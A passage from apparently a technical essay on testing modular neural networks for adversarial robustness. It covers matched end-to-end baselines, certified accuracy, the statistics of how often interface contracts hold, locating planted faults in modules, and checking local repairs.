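Even very strong attacks miss some counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in networks and kept only those that neither AutoAttack nor a gradient attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each had found. The networks had at most 75 inputs, compared with 3,072 for a small photograph.

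### A matched end-to-end network

A modular network may beat an end-to-end one because it is larger or was trained on more data or for longer. FedProphet's gain in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for example, may be partly due to longer training. To attribute a gain to the modular design, an experimenter has to match the two networks in size, training data and computation, and test both with the same attacks, verifier and time limit.

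Nobody can correct for a difference in network size afterwards, because its effect on certified accuracy isn't consistent. Widening the competition's CIFAR-10 networks lowered their certified accuracy. But on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Ladner and colleagues report that widening raised it slightly, from 27.81% to 28.35% at a budget of 1/255, even though the share of timeouts rose from 2.36% to 4.01%.

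The comparison needs accuracy on unaltered inputs, attacked accuracy and certified accuracy, because a network can do well on one and badly on another, as De Palma's teacher networks did. Detecting small differences requires large test sets. For a certified accuracy of 64%, the 95% margin of error is about four points with 500 test images and about one point with 10,000. Training each network several times would show how much of the difference comes from the random starting weights.

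A modular method usually changes both the training and the verification, so each needs a separate test. Since the chain of budgets doesn't depend on the training, an experimenter can certify both a modularly trained network and an end-to-end trained one in two ways, block by block and as a whole. If certifying block by block raises certified robustness as much for the end-to-end network as for the modular one, the benefit comes from the verification method, not from modular training.

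Verifying the whole end-to-end network is more feasible than it used to be. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG16, which classifies full-size ImageNet photographs, and the winner proved all 18 properties set for it. Some of those properties allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winner settled 80% of the problems within 100 seconds each, after the proposers had removed the easiest ones.

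In 2025, the National Academies judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models and named VGG16 as an example of a hard-to-verify network. The competition result is clear progress, but VGG16 dates from 2014, so the gap to current models is still large. But for networks of a few million parameters, the computation verification requires is no longer a good reason to leave out the end-to-end comparison.

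### How often the interface assumptions hold

A composed certificate covers an input only if the values at each interface satisfy the next module's assumption. Engineers who don't measure how often these assumptions hold may mistake a conditional guarantee for an unconditional one.

Suppose they check an assumption on 300 independent inputs and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

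$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or just under 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The inputs do have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, 300 consecutive frames from a camera cover ten seconds of one scene and may amount to little more than a single test.

Now suppose a system has ten modules, and each meets its contract 99% of the time. In the worst case, the failures never coincide, so their rates add up:

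$$P(\text{all ten contracts hold}) \ge 1 - 10 \times 0.01 = 0.90.$$

If the failures are independent, the figure is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, which is hardly better. If they always happen together, it is 0.99, but engineers can rely on that figure only if they have evidence that the failures coincide. Guaranteeing 99% for the system from separate module figures would require each module to meet its contract 99.9% of the time, and showing that takes about 3,000 tests per module without a failure.

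The uncertainty also adds up. If each of the ten figures has its own 95% confidence level, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. Checking all ten contracts on the same runs of the complete system requires much less testing. If 300 independent runs pass without a failure at any interface, the engineers can be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than 1% of runs.

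Neither calculation covers an adversary. Both assume that inputs are drawn the same way as the test inputs, whereas an attacker searches for failures and can use the same one every time. A contract that fails on one photograph in a million would almost certainly pass 300 tests, but an attacker who has that photograph can make it fail every time. One of Zhou and colleagues' networks shows how rare such an input can be. The network has 75 input dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.2, and its planted counterexamples lie about 0.0007 from the nearest correctly classified input. If the misclassified region around one of them were a cube of that size, a random change within the budget would hit it with a probability of about $10^{-183}$. No practical amount of random testing would find such a region, so a claim about an adversary needs a certificate.

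Some assumptions can't be monitored in use. A monitor can check whether a distance lies between 0 and 50 metres, but not whether a photograph is within 8/255 of the unaltered version, because the system never receives the unaltered version. The same applies to the chain of budgets, where each contract limits the change from a value that only the unaltered photograph would produce. Engineers can measure how often such contracts hold on test images they alter themselves, but they can't confirm that the contracts hold for a photograph taken on the road.

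For assumptions that a system can check, Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating tests near the limits of the contracts and at the transitions between normal and degraded operation. They also want engineers to record the conditions around each failure. The National Academies point out that in most applications, changes in conditions such as weather matter more than small changes to pixels. The rates should therefore be reported separately for each condition, as in Watson and colleagues' error tables for bright and dark images.

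### Faults planted in known modules

To test failure localisation, an experimenter plants a fault in one module and confirms that the system fails on some inputs. Restoring the original module should remove the failures. An engineer or an automatic method then receives the system's outputs and interface values and tries to identify the faulty module without being told which one it is. Without such a test, readers can mistake a clear description of the modules for evidence that faults can be located.

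The localisation score means little unless it is compared with guessing. With five modules, a random guess is right 20% of the time. But if 40 of 100 planted faults are in the camera module, always naming that module scores 40%. A method that scores 45% is well above random guessing but may be no better than always naming the camera module, because the margin of error is about ten points.

The claim also needs a comparison with methods that don't rely on modular training. The experimenter could divide a matched end-to-end network at the same depths, plant similar faults and store the interface values from a fault-free copy. Substituting those values into the faulty network, one interface at a time, shows where the error enters. If this locates faults as well in the end-to-end network as in the modular one, modular training hasn't made them easier to find.

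Zhou and colleagues' training method may help make the planted faults resemble natural ones. It trains a network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist attacks on all other inputs. An experimenter could train one module this way while keeping the others frozen, which would leave that module's ordinary behaviour largely intact.

Some test cases should have no single faulty module. Murray's tampered network is a good example, because the large numbers in the hidden layer and the correction in the output layer cancel almost exactly. Restoring only one layer would ruin the network, so the engineer has to restore both. Other cases should have no fault at all, such as a photograph so muddy that it violates the first module's assumption. A method that always identifies one module as faulty will be wrong in all these cases, and an engineer who trusts it will repair something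 that works.

### Repairs with a local recheck

The last test is whether engineers can use the modules to fix something with little work. They change one module, recheck only that module's contract and predict that the system will be better and no less safe. Then they remeasure the whole system's accuracy on unaltered and attacked inputs, along with its certified accuracy. This last step is needed because improving one module can make the whole system worse, which Wu and colleagues call a self-defeating improvement.

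The results should include the inputs that the system handled correctly before the repair, because an average can rise even when the system starts failing on a class it used to handle. The attacks should also be repeated by an attacker who knows about the new module, because an attack tuned to the old module may fail on the new one even if the new one isn't robust.

A few successful repairs are weak evidence. If 20 repairs pass the local check and none harms the system, the true rate of harmful repairs could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 tests. The comparison should also include retraining and rechecking the whole network with the same amount of computation. If that takes an afternoon and gives a better system, being able to replace one module is of little use.

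When a repair passes the local check but makes the system worse, the contract is missing a requirement that the other modules depend on. Engineers can add that requirement and then test the new check on the earlier repairs to see whether it rejects the harmful ones and still accepts the useful ones.
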